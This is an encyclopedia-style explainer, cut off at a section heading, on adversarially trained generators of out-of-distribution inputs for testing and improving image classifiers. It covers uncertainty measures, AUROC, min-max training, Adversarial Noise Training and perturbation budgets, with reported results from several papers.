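# Adversarially Trained Generators of Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Testing Model Uncertainty and Robustness

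## What is an adversarially trained generator of out-of-distribution inputs?

A machine-learning model learns from a finite set of examples and tends to work best on inputs that resemble them. An adversarially trained generator of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is a second program, usually a neural network, trained to produce inputs that the first model handles badly and that would rarely or never appear in its training data. The training is adversarial because it adjusts the generator's parameters to increase the first model's errors. The distribution in "out-of-distribution" is the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. Researchers build these generators either to find where a finished model fails or to give a model still in training harder examples to learn from.

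### A snow-covered sign and a cat

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, one might be trained to recognize traffic signs using only photographs taken in fair weather. If it is then given a photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow, it should still classify it as a stop sign. A photograph of a cat fits none of the classes, so the classifier should leave it to a person or a fallback system instead of assigning it a class.

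The snow is an example of covariate shift, in which inputs change in appearance or frequency but the correct label for each stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, with no change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input. The cat is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to none of the model's classes. An image can show both shifts at once, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, with a bicycle the system has never encountered as an example of semantic shift and familiar objects at night as an example of covariate shift.

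According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a model should usually keep classifying correctly under covariate shift and make no prediction under semantic shift. For some medical images, however, the designers may want a model that rejects all inputs unlike its training data, including those with only covariate shift. The right response to an odd input therefore depends partly on what the model is for. Usage of the term "OOD" also varies. Manchingal (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that some researchers reserve it for new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The wider sense suits generators better, since much of what they produce is a familiar object in an unfamiliar form.

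Both problems occur on real roads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested a recogniser for 41 classes of Indian traffic sign on video from a moving car. The recogniser labelled 75% of signs correctly in dense city traffic, 69% in rain and 37% in footage chosen for its out-of-distribution signs. The 37% figure covers both known signs in non-standard physical forms and boards that match none of the 41 classes. The system labelled one unfamiliar directional board "unknown", but it labelled a large decorative blue board "direction" with 89% confidence. Because the software keeps a label once confidence passes 60% over several frames, the mistake would have persisted as the car drove on.

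"Failure" therefore has two meanings, depending on the generator's job. A generator of snowy signs must produce images that still have a correct label, and the model fails if it gives a different one. A generator of cats must produce images for which none of the model's labels is correct, and the model fails if it answers confidently. Success at one job can hurt the other. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the detectors of the time, though meant to catch new classes, relied heavily on changes in appearance, so they tended to reject altered images of classes they should have accepted. Rejecting a snowy stop sign is better than reading it as a speed limit, but a car that rejects every sign in winter is still not much use.

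### Confidence and the two sources of uncertainty

A neural classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where z_c is the logit of class c. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest of them is the softmax confidence. Raise the first logit from 4 to 5 and the confidence goes to 0.98. The probabilities always sum to one over the classes on the list, so unless the designers have added a class for "none of these", the cat's probability has to land on some traffic sign.

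The network often assigns most of the probability to one class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. That network is a decade old, but the blue board example shows that the problem persists.

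A second common measure, predictive entropy, uses the whole set of probabilities rather than only the largest:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the three probabilities above, it is about 0.40 bits (using base-2 logarithms), out of a possible 1.58. Either measure can serve as an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the model's answer is unreliable.

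A high uncertainty score can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity that more labels of the same kind would not resolve, as when a scratched sign could say 30 or 80 and the people who labelled the training images were split over signs like it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the model has seen too few signs of some type, and more examples would help. Manchingal illustrates the difference with roulette. A gambler who knows how a wheel behaves still cannot predict the next spin, but a gambler choosing among several unexamined wheels also doesn't know the odds.

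*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that entropy alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The standard remedy is to train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. Suppose two models are given the scratched sign and each assigns 50% to "30" and 50% to "80". Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction. If instead one model assigns 100% to "30" and the other 100% to "80", the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The method subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction and treats the difference as epistemic uncertainty, which is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

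The subtraction separates noise from ignorance imperfectly. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either one depending on the model and the features it uses. The epistemic part can also be too low when the models disagree but each spreads its probability widely. This matters in practice because a generator rewarded only for raising entropy may just produce signs smudged halfway between 30 and 80, where doubt is the correct response and no amount of training data would remove it.

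### Measuring whether a detector separates the inputs

An OOD detector rejects an input when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

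Suppose a test contains 20 ordinary signs and 5 pictures of animals. Eighteen of the signs score 0.1, one scores 0.4 and one scores 0.7. The animals score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 100 ways to pair an animal with a sign. The lowest-scoring animal scores higher than 18 signs, the next two score higher than 19 each, and the last two score higher than all 20. The animal therefore has the higher score in 96 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

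AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a working system needs one. The true negative rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs the detector rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. ("Positive" here means a normal input.) Accepting 19 of the 20 signs puts the threshold just above 0.4, and the detector then rejects four out of five animals, a rate of 80%. Although its AUROC of 0.96 is nearly perfect, the detector still accepts one animal in five as a traffic sign. Some papers report the complement, the false positive rate, which here would be 20%.

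By these measures, softmax confidence was more useful than its absolute values suggest. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit network printed letters, its average confidence was 92%, but confidence still tended to be lower than on real digits, enough for an AUROC of 0.85. How well this works depends heavily on the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and separated its test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a different network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with another collection of scenes. The AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, and at the 95% setting it rejected 14% of the scenes.

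Scores need not come from softmax. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) uses separate networks for the class, shape and colour of German traffic signs, along with rules about which shape and colour each class should have. A simple version reached an AUROC above 0.86. The choice of score matters because a generator can be trained against any score whose gradient can be computed or estimated.

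### The objective

Most adversarially trained generators are variations on one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P,\; z\sim N}\big[\,L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x,z)),\,y\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(g_\phi(x,z),\,x\big)\le \varepsilon$$

The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct label, drawn from the training distribution P. The generator g, with adjustable parameters φ, turns x into a new input using z, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution N. The model under test is f, with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. 𝔼 is the average over inputs and random numbers. The distance between the new input and the original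 is d, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed.

In practice, min-max training alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. The computer takes a batch of signs, has the generator alter them, and computes the classifier's loss. It then uses calculus to find which way to move each generator parameter to raise that loss, and takes a small step in that direction while keeping within the budget. Next it holds the generator fixed and adjusts the classifier to lower the loss. It repeats both steps for many thousands of rounds.

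Without the constraint, the easiest way to make a classifier misread a stop sign would be to paint a speed limit over it. The exercise would then be pointless, because the classifier's answer would be correct and the label y would be wrong. The budget only roughly prevents this. It limits the size of the change but doesn't directly limit how the change affects the sign's meaning, so a small change in the wrong place could still turn a 30 into an 80.

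Inputs that the model should refuse have no correct label y, so the loss has to penalise confidence instead. Lee and colleagues' generator produces inputs of this second kind, and they measure confidence by how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform across the classes.

Training two networks against each other became well known through the generative adversarial network, or GAN, of 2014. A GAN's generator G turns random numbers z into outputs such as images, while a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is a real one from the training data. Training adjusts D's parameters to raise the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones, and adjusts G's parameters to lower that sum. If all goes well, the generated images end up looking like the training data, which is the opposite of what an OOD generator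 is for. An adversarially trained OOD generator is instead trained against the model whose failures are of interest, sometimes with a discriminator added to keep the images plausible. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists three known problems with GANs: unstable training, results that are hard to reproduce, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. Mode collapse is a particular worry in testing, because once a generator reliably exposes one weakness, training puts little pressure on it to expose others.

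### How a generator differs from an attack and from random noise

There are two older ways to get difficult inputs. Random augmentation, which takes less computation, adds noise, blur or rotation drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. A per-input attack searches for the permitted change to one image that most increases the loss on that image, and starts a new search for each image. The result is called an adversarial example. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses per-input attacks while training a model that analyzes children's heart recordings. It runs these searches only on recordings for which the model's output entropy is high.

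A trained generator falls between random changes and a separate attack on each image. It learns a distribution of hard inputs, and after training it can produce new ones with a single pass through the network. Suppose there are four sign images and only two permitted changes, snow and glare. Snow makes the classifier fail on three of the images, and glare makes it fail on the fourth. Choosing between snow and glare by coin toss causes failures half the time. A generator that must treat all images alike will learn to add snow and will succeed three times in four. An attack on each image separately succeeds every time. A generator that can see the image before altering it may get close to the attack's success rate, but it can't exceed that rate with the same permitted changes.

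So a model that withstands a generator may still fail under an attack. But the generator produces a more general finding. An engineer can act on the finding that a classifier fails in snow, but usually not on four unrelated patterns of altered pixels.

### Testing a finished model and training a new one

To test a finished model, an engineer can run only half of the formula, freezing θ and training just the generator. This produces a collection of failures. The average loss on them is a lower bound on the model's worst possible loss within the budget, since a better generator might have found worse failures. The test is useful only if the failures are real, meaning that a person would still recognise the sign and its label would still be correct.

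When the generator and the model are trained together, the generated inputs serve to change the model. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) uses a noise generator in both ways, first training it against a fixed image classifier and then training the two jointly. The ordinary alternative in that paper is to add random noise of a chosen strength to half of the images in each batch and leave the rest clean to preserve accuracy on normal images.

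When a classifier is trained jointly with a generator, the generated inputs become part of its training distribution. If it has learned from a few million generated images of snowy signs, good results on similar images are no longer evidence of how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The generator has also trained against earlier versions of the classifier, and may have stopped improving for reasons unrelated to the classifier's strength. A fairer test is to freeze the new classifier and train a new generator against it, preferably one that can make changes the first could not.

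## How is a noise generator trained against a classifier?

Adversarial Noise Training is a simple example because its generator can only add noise to an image. Rusak, Schott and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, to train classifiers that keep working on grainy, blurred or snowy photographs. Most of their experiments start from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, already trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Their main test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common corruptions, at five strengths each, to a separate set of ImageNet photographs.

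### A generator with 983 parameters

The objective is the min-max formula from the previous section, with added noise δ as the only permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P,\; z\sim N}\big[\,L\big(f_\theta(\operatorname{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \delta=g_\phi(z),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the clip function sets any value outside that range to the nearer limit. The generator receives the random numbers z but not the image x, so it must learn to produce noise that raises the loss on average over all images. The size of the noise, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

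The generator is a stack of four convolutional layers. A convolution computes each output pixel from a small window of input pixels. Here the window is 1×1, so the noise at each pixel is computed only from the three random numbers (one per colour) that enter at that pixel, using the same calculation across the image. The noise at one pixel is therefore independent of the noise at its neighbours, and the generator cannot produce stripes or blobs. It can learn the mix of noise sizes, for example whether to change every pixel a little or a few pixels a lot. The first three layers each output 20 numbers per pixel and the last outputs three, which takes 983 adjustable parameters in total, compared with about 25.6 million in ResNet-50.

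Training against adversaries with more freedom than the noise generator lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on per-input attacks. It classified 29.1% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For a larger network with similar training, accuracy in fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

To enforce the size limit, the program multiplies each noise sample by a single number that brings it to exactly size ε. A white pixel can't get any brighter, so clipping removes part of the noise. The program therefore has to solve for the multiplier that gives size ε after clipping. *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* gives ε as 135. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 pixel values, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.35 per value, which is large on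 a scale from 0 to 1.

### Old noise and new generators

Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, with a few update steps for each. Of the 70 images in each classifier batch, 35 stay clean, the current generator adds noise to 21, and generators saved earlier in training add noise to the other 14.

Training on noise from the saved generators is meant to keep the classifier from forgetting how to handle earlier kinds of noise. Suppose a generator can produce either rare bright specks or a faint grain over the whole image. A classifier recently trained on specks might get 10% of specked images wrong and 50% of grainy ones, and after training on grain the two figures might swap. The generator switches to whichever noise causes more errors and the classifier adapts, but its worst error rate soon returns to 50%. If the saved generators kept both kinds of noise in each batch,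 the classifier might get only 15% of each wrong.

Training can fail to converge even with small steps. In the simplest game of this type, one player adjusts θ to lower the product θφ and the other adjusts φ to raise it. The equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. If the players start from θ = 1 and φ = 0 and take turns updating with a step size of 0.1, the parameters circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds without converging.

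Adversarial Noise Training uses saved generators to guard against forgetting. When Rusak and colleagues left them out, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% they got from well-chosen random noise without an adversary.

A generator can also get stuck in a local optimum. If it produces specks, and none of the noises between specks and grain fool the classifier, small steps will never take it to grain. The classifier will look more robust than it is. To avoid this, the program pauses every third of an epoch (one pass through the training data) and replaces the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier. Over 80 epochs, that makes about 240 generators. Rusak and colleagues call this step crucial, though their tables include no run without it. The noise distributions they plot from different points in training have different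 shapes, as one would expect if successive generators settle in different local optima.

### How much noise it takes to cause an error

To compare kinds of noise, the researchers add a sample of noise to each test image, increase its size until the classifier gets the image wrong, and take the median of these sizes over all test images. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median was 39.0 with Gaussian noise, 39.1 with uniform noise and 16.2 with noise from a trained generator, so the learned noise typically caused an error at less than half the size.

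They repeated the measurement after training. For learned noise, they used four new generators, each trained from a different random start against the finished classifier.

| How the classifier was trained | Gaussian noise needed | Newly learned noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, one tuned strength | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 130.1 | 24.0 |
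| Adversarial Noise Training | 136.7 | 95.4 |

The third row, from the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, is the most informative. A classifier trained on five strengths of Gaussian noise withstands Gaussian noise almost as well as the adversarially trained one, but learned noise breaks it at a quarter of the size needed to break the other. This is good evidence that a trained generator can find weaknesses that random sampling misses, at least for noise of this type. The new generators had the same 1×1 design as those in training, so the 95.4 doesn't measure how well the classifier would withstand noise with spatial structure.

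Robustness to the noise cost almost nothing on clean photographs, where accuracy went from 76.1% to 76.0%.

### Tuned random noise does most of the work

The adversary contributes much less on ImageNet-C. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so the last column, which excludes them, better shows whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of corruption.

| How the classifier was trained | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions other than noise |
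|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, one tuned strength | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 1×1 | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3×3 | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of image edits) | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Training with tuned Gaussian noise gains 10.2 points over ordinary training, and the adversary adds another 1.7. Without the noise corruptions, the gains are 4.8 and 0.6 points. AugMix, which blends randomly chosen edits such as rotations and colour changes and has no adversary, does better than either approach on the non-noise corruptions.

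Tuning the Gaussian noise mattered a good deal. Rusak and colleagues varied its standard deviation and found that accuracy peaked at about 0.5. Mixing several strengths instead of using one lowered accuracy on the other corruptions. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from random noise. One group had added noise to every image, with a strength drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and raised the accuracy of a different network, InceptionV3, from 38.8% to 42.7%. With half of each batch clean and a fixed strength of 0.5, Rusak and colleagues raised the same type of network from 41.6% to 50.2%. The runs differ in other ways too (the earlier group trained from scratch), but the better recipe for random noise seems to have improved accuracy more than the adversary did.

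The adversary also depends on that recipe. The researchers set its size limit to 135, the average size of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 after clipping. So a manual search using scores on ImageNet-C itself had already found the right strength, and the generator only had to find a shape of noise at that strength that was harder for the classifier. They also tried a limit that grew with the classifier's accuracy, but saw no improvement.

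An experiment with smaller generators tested how much the shape of the noise distribution matters. The smallest generator has one layer and 12 parameters. It can only rescale, shift and mix the three colour values, so when its input is Gaussian noise, its output is Gaussian too. Training against it gave the classifier 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C, practically the same as training with tuned Gaussian noise. The four-layer generator can produce other shapes, and training against it gave 51.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from the three noise corruptions, where accuracy rose by about 7 points each. Accuracy also rose by 4 points on low-contrast images, but it hardly changed on most other corruptions and fell by 2 points on zoom blur. On MNIST-C, a similar test with handwritten digits, adversarial noise and tuned Gaussian noise both gave 92.4% accuracy.

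The benefit may not come from constant opposition between the generator and the classifier. When the classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions, it still reached 51.1% on all corruptions and 47.3% with the noise corruptions excluded. This suggests that variety in the noise accounts for much of the benefit, though the paper covers this variant in only a couple of sentences.

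Snow is the only case where changing the generator's design had a clear and specific effect. Snowflakes cover several neighbouring pixels, which 1×1 noise cannot imitate. The researchers therefore gave one layer a 3×3 window, so that nearby pixels could change together, and reduced the size limit to 70 to offset the extra freedom. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, although the average over all corruptions fell slightly. The best overall result, 52.6%, came from combining 3×3 noise with training photographs repainted in random artistic styles. This combination reached 48% on snow, but so did repainted photographs with plain Gaussian noise. Based on the rounded figures for each corruption, both combinations also average 50.5% on everything except noise, so the adversarial noise no longer has an advantage on those corruptions.

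These results are for networks from 2020 and earlier. More recent work has improved robustness to corruptions without an adversary. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combine computer-generated training images with style transfer. They report the best results to date on three smaller benchmarks: 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C.

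### Generators that change each image differently

Researchers were building generators that receive the image, and can fit their changes to it, before Adversarial Noise Training. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network to turn an image x into a similar image x′ that a fixed classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t. The training lowers the sum

$$\beta\,L_2(x',x)\;+\;L_2\big(f(x'),\,r(f(x),t)\big)$$

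where L₂ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a target r, which the program makes by taking the original probabilities, setting class t to 1.5 times the largest of them, and rescaling so that they sum to one. If the classifier gives a digit 80% for "3", 15% for "8" and 5% for "7", and the target is 7, the new probabilities are about 37%, 7% and 56%. The true class stays in second place, so the generator has little reason to change the image more than it must.

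The weight β sets how heavily the generator is penalised for distance from the original input, but that distance has no fixed limit. With one design, cutting β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate on handwritten digits from 69.1% to 95.9%, but also made the digits harder to recognise.

The generators worked poorly on classifiers they had not been trained against. One succeeded 82.5% of the time against its own target but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four other digit classifiers. The rate was 15.7% even on the one that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised its success on two unseen ones to 34.7% and 64.1%. A generator trained against a single network evidently learns a lot that is specific to that network. This is a problem for joint training because the classifier keeps changing, so what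 the generator has learned goes out of date.

Some of these generators also visibly collapsed. One that was meant to make the classifier label photographs "soccer ball" added roughly the same ghostly ball to every picture, whether or not this fooled the classifier. Other designs made much more varied changes. Baluja and Fischer suggested training a classifier against a varied set of generators and replacing any that stopped succeeding, but they did not test the idea. Adversarial Noise Training does something similar by regularly replacing its generators.

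### Why an adversary collapses, and the entropy term

Collapse is more than an accident of training, because the usual objective rewards it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the dominant approach to adversarial examples as training on a worst-case perturbation of each image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, replace the single perturbation with a probability distribution p over perturbations, in the hope that a classifier trained on many different ones will withstand attacks it has not met. For each image, the adversary looks for the distribution that maximises

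$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

where H is the entropy of the distribution and λ sets its weight.

Without the entropy term, the adversary does best by putting all its probability on the single worst perturbation, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. Suppose there are two perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. The classifier should learn to resist both, since they are almost equally harmful, but an adversary that maximises average loss will never use the second. With the entropy term, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(L/λ), the same form as softmax. The adversary then uses the first perturbation almost always when λ = 0.01, 73% of the time when λ = 0.1, and about 52% of the time when λ = 1.

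Dong and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, but their images have 3,072 pixel values and the entropy adds up over all of them, so the entropy term has far more influence than in an example with two options. The resulting perturbations were more spread out than those from repeated runs of a standard attack, with an average distance between them of 1.95 instead of 1.56. Raising λ made the perturbations more varied and the classifier generally more robust, but robustness fell again when λ was too large, because the adversary then produced perturbations that were varied but harmless.

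One experiment compared a separate search for each image with two trained generators. One generator outputs the mean and spread of a distribution for each image, and the other turns the image and some random numbers directly into a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack in a set. Ordinary adversarial training scored 48.3%, the per-image search 50.6%, and the two generators 50.0% and 49.8%. The generators scored less than a point below the per-image search and saved a lot of computation, since each step of that search takes about five times the work of ordinary adversarial training.

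However, their generators were weaker than a per-image attack, at least on an undefended classifier. The per-image attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, while the two generators reduced it to 9.2% and 9.8%. On defended classifiers, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Dong and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why a stuck generator is harmful. Under some smoothness conditions, if one distribution is the adversary's unique best choice, then the step that lowers the classifier's loss against that distribution also lowers its worst-case loss. This requires the adversary to have found the true maximum. If it has only reached a local maximum, the classifier may be improving against a distribution that isn't the worst one. In practice nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it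 works.

### A generator that helps the classifier

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) trains its Meta Noise Generator to improve the classifier, so the method is not min-max, though it looks similar to these methods. For each batch, the program first makes a temporary copy of the classifier and trains the copy for one step on images with the generator's noise. It then measures the copy's loss on adversarial examples from a randomly chosen attack and adjusts the generator to lower that loss. Finally, it updates the real classifier on adversarial examples, with a penalty if the classifier's answers differ between the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

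The generator's reward is the classifier's progress after a step of training. The generator isn't rewarded for finding the most damaging noise, and the cycle of adaptation that causes forgetting doesn't arise in the same way, since both networks are trained to lower a loss. But because the generator is trained to produce useful training material, its noise no longer tests the classifier, and an engineer learns little from it about where the classifier fails.

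Replacing random noise with the generator's noise improved accuracy modestly. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over several attacks rose from 55.4% to 57.2%, and worst-case accuracy rose from 40.6% to 41.4%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, average accuracy rose by about 4 points and worst-case accuracy by about 3.

Madaan and colleagues also tested Adversarial Noise Training for comparison. On CIFAR-10, it kept clean accuracy at 94.6%, but accuracy under their attacks was 0.0%. Rusak and colleagues had found that it slightly improved resistance to attacks on ImageNet, but those attacks used much smaller perturbations. Both results are consistent with the method protecting against the kind of noise its generator can make but adding little protection against attacks tailored to each image.

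### Learned adversaries in 2025

Two papers from 2025 return to perturbation networks, with different ways of limiting the damage that the adversary does to training. A defender doesn't know which attack will come, so *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs. It trains a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, to do well on average over these altered inputs. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker always picks the worst input and the network has fixed weights. The distribution over altered inputs can come from a known attack with added randomness, a mixture of known attacks, or a separately trained network.

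The share of clean images again made a large difference with the learned attacker. A digit classifier trained only on the attacker's outputs got 59% of clean digits right. Training on an equal mix of clean images and attacker outputs, the split Rusak and colleagues used, raised this to 96%. The mix also gave better accuracy under a strong 50-step attack, at 60% instead of 47%.

Training with a hand-made mixture of known attacks worked slightly better on digits than training with the learned attacker. It gave 97% accuracy on clean images and 70% under the 50-step attack, compared with 6% for an undefended network under the same attack. The ranking was less consistent on two tasks where the model predicts a number instead of a class. When Arce and colleagues attacked models that predict wine quality, the typical error rose at most from 0.79 to 0.96 for the model trained with the learned attacker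 and from 0.74 to 1.53 for the one trained with the mixture. The mixture did better on building energy use. The main attraction of a learned attacker is probably that the designer doesn't have to list the likely attacks in advance.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, train the generator first and the real classifier afterwards, rather than training both together. They train the generator for ten epochs against a stand-in classifier, giving the classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch and then holding them fixed. This prevents the generator from specialising in one network's quirks, which was the weakness that Baluja and Fischer had found. They then freeze the generator and use it as an image filter while training the real classifier. Since only the classifier is learning at this stage, the two networks cannot keep adapting to each other, and the same generator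 can be used with any number of classifiers. But the generator also cannot respond when a classifier becomes immune to it.

With the generator, reported CIFAR-10 accuracy under a standard multi-step attack rose from 0.4% to 48.8%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 91.1% to 92.3%. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, with a similar network and nearly the same perturbation limit, full adversarial training reached 50.0% under such an attack but only 86.9% on clean images. On ordinary image changes, AugMix did better than the generator against distortions, and another random method did better against geometric changes.

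The attack figures may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues show that softening the training labels, so that the correct class gets a target below 100%, can by itself raise accuracy under a single-step attack from 4% to 44% for a classifier trained with AugMix. On CIFAR-100, their classifier got 30.5% right under the multi-step attack and 19.5% under the single-step one. A multi-step search with the same limit should do at least as much damage, so the attack probably failed to find the worst perturbations. The undefended network also scored higher under the multi-step attack, which suggests that the problem lies in the test. Dong and colleagues give an example of a misleading result, in which an earlier defence scored 70.9% under a 20-step attack but 37.5% under a different attack with the same limit. A new generator trained against the finished classifier, like the four that Rusak and colleagues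 used, could test whether the robustness extends beyond the frozen filter.

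## How far from the training data may the generator go?

A generator with no limit can raise a classifier's loss by destroying the image. If it turns every photograph a uniform grey, the classifier can only guess, and an engineer learns nothing from its errors about how it handles snow. If the limit is very tight, the generated images look just like the training photographs, so the classifier's errors on them reveal little about unfamiliar conditions.

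*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on a classifier's error on the corrupted inputs it will meet in use. The bound is the share of corruptions that lie outside the perturbation budget plus the share of inputs whose correct label could change under a perturbation within the budget. If these shares are 5% and 2%, the error is at most 7%. The bound assumes unlimited training data, a network flexible enough to be right everywhere, and an adversary that always finds the worst change. A larger budget covers more corruptions but also puts more inputs at risk of changing class. Nobody knows either share in advance, so designers limit something that a program can compute.

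### Equal norms, unequal damage

The simplest budget limits the changes to the pixel values. It allows every image in the set

$$S(x)=\{\,x+\delta:\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The norm is the largest change to any single value when p = ∞, and the ℓ₂ distance when p = 2. Adversarial Noise Training keeps the ℓ₂ distance at exactly ε.

Attacks are commonly limited to changing each value in an image by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by the full 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an ℓ₂ distance of 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12. The adversarial noise generator moved images about 11 times as far, with a radius of 135.

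A change of 8/255 is barely visible. At 135/255, heavy coloured grain covers the photograph, but a stop sign that fills much of the frame is still recognisable. The noise at each pixel is independent, so most of it cancels out when averaged over a larger area. A single value typically changes by about 0.35, but the average over a block of 10×10 pixels changes by only about 0.035. A viewer looking at the whole sign does something like this averaging.

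Other changes of the same size can do far more damage. An ℓ₂ limit of 12 allows a program to switch about 49 pixels between black and white, which the limit of 8/255 per value would forbid. On a distant sign, that is enough to turn a 3 into an 8 by closing its left side. With a limit of 135, the program could cover the number on a larger sign with a solid square 78 pixels wide. Brightening every value by 0.35 would also use the full 135 (ignoring clipping), but the sign would stay readable. A picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide looks the same after a shift of one pixel, yet every value changes by 1 and the distance is 388, the largest possible.

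Radii for images of different sizes also can't be compared directly. For handwritten digits, the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* gives a best radius of 10, compared with 135 for the photographs. A digit image has only 784 values, so the typical change per value is about 0.36, practically the same as for the photographs.

Designers can list the permitted changes instead of limiting them with a norm. *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets ranges by hand for its random changes, such as rotation by up to 30 degrees and brightness from 0.1 to 1.9 times the original. A 30-degree rotation is very large in ℓ₂ distance but usually harmless. Such ranges are easy to understand, but they cover only changes that someone thought of, and their safety depends on how well that person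 knows the task. For example, the paper's list also includes mirror flips, which would turn a "turn left" arrow into "turn right".

### Distances computed from a network's activations

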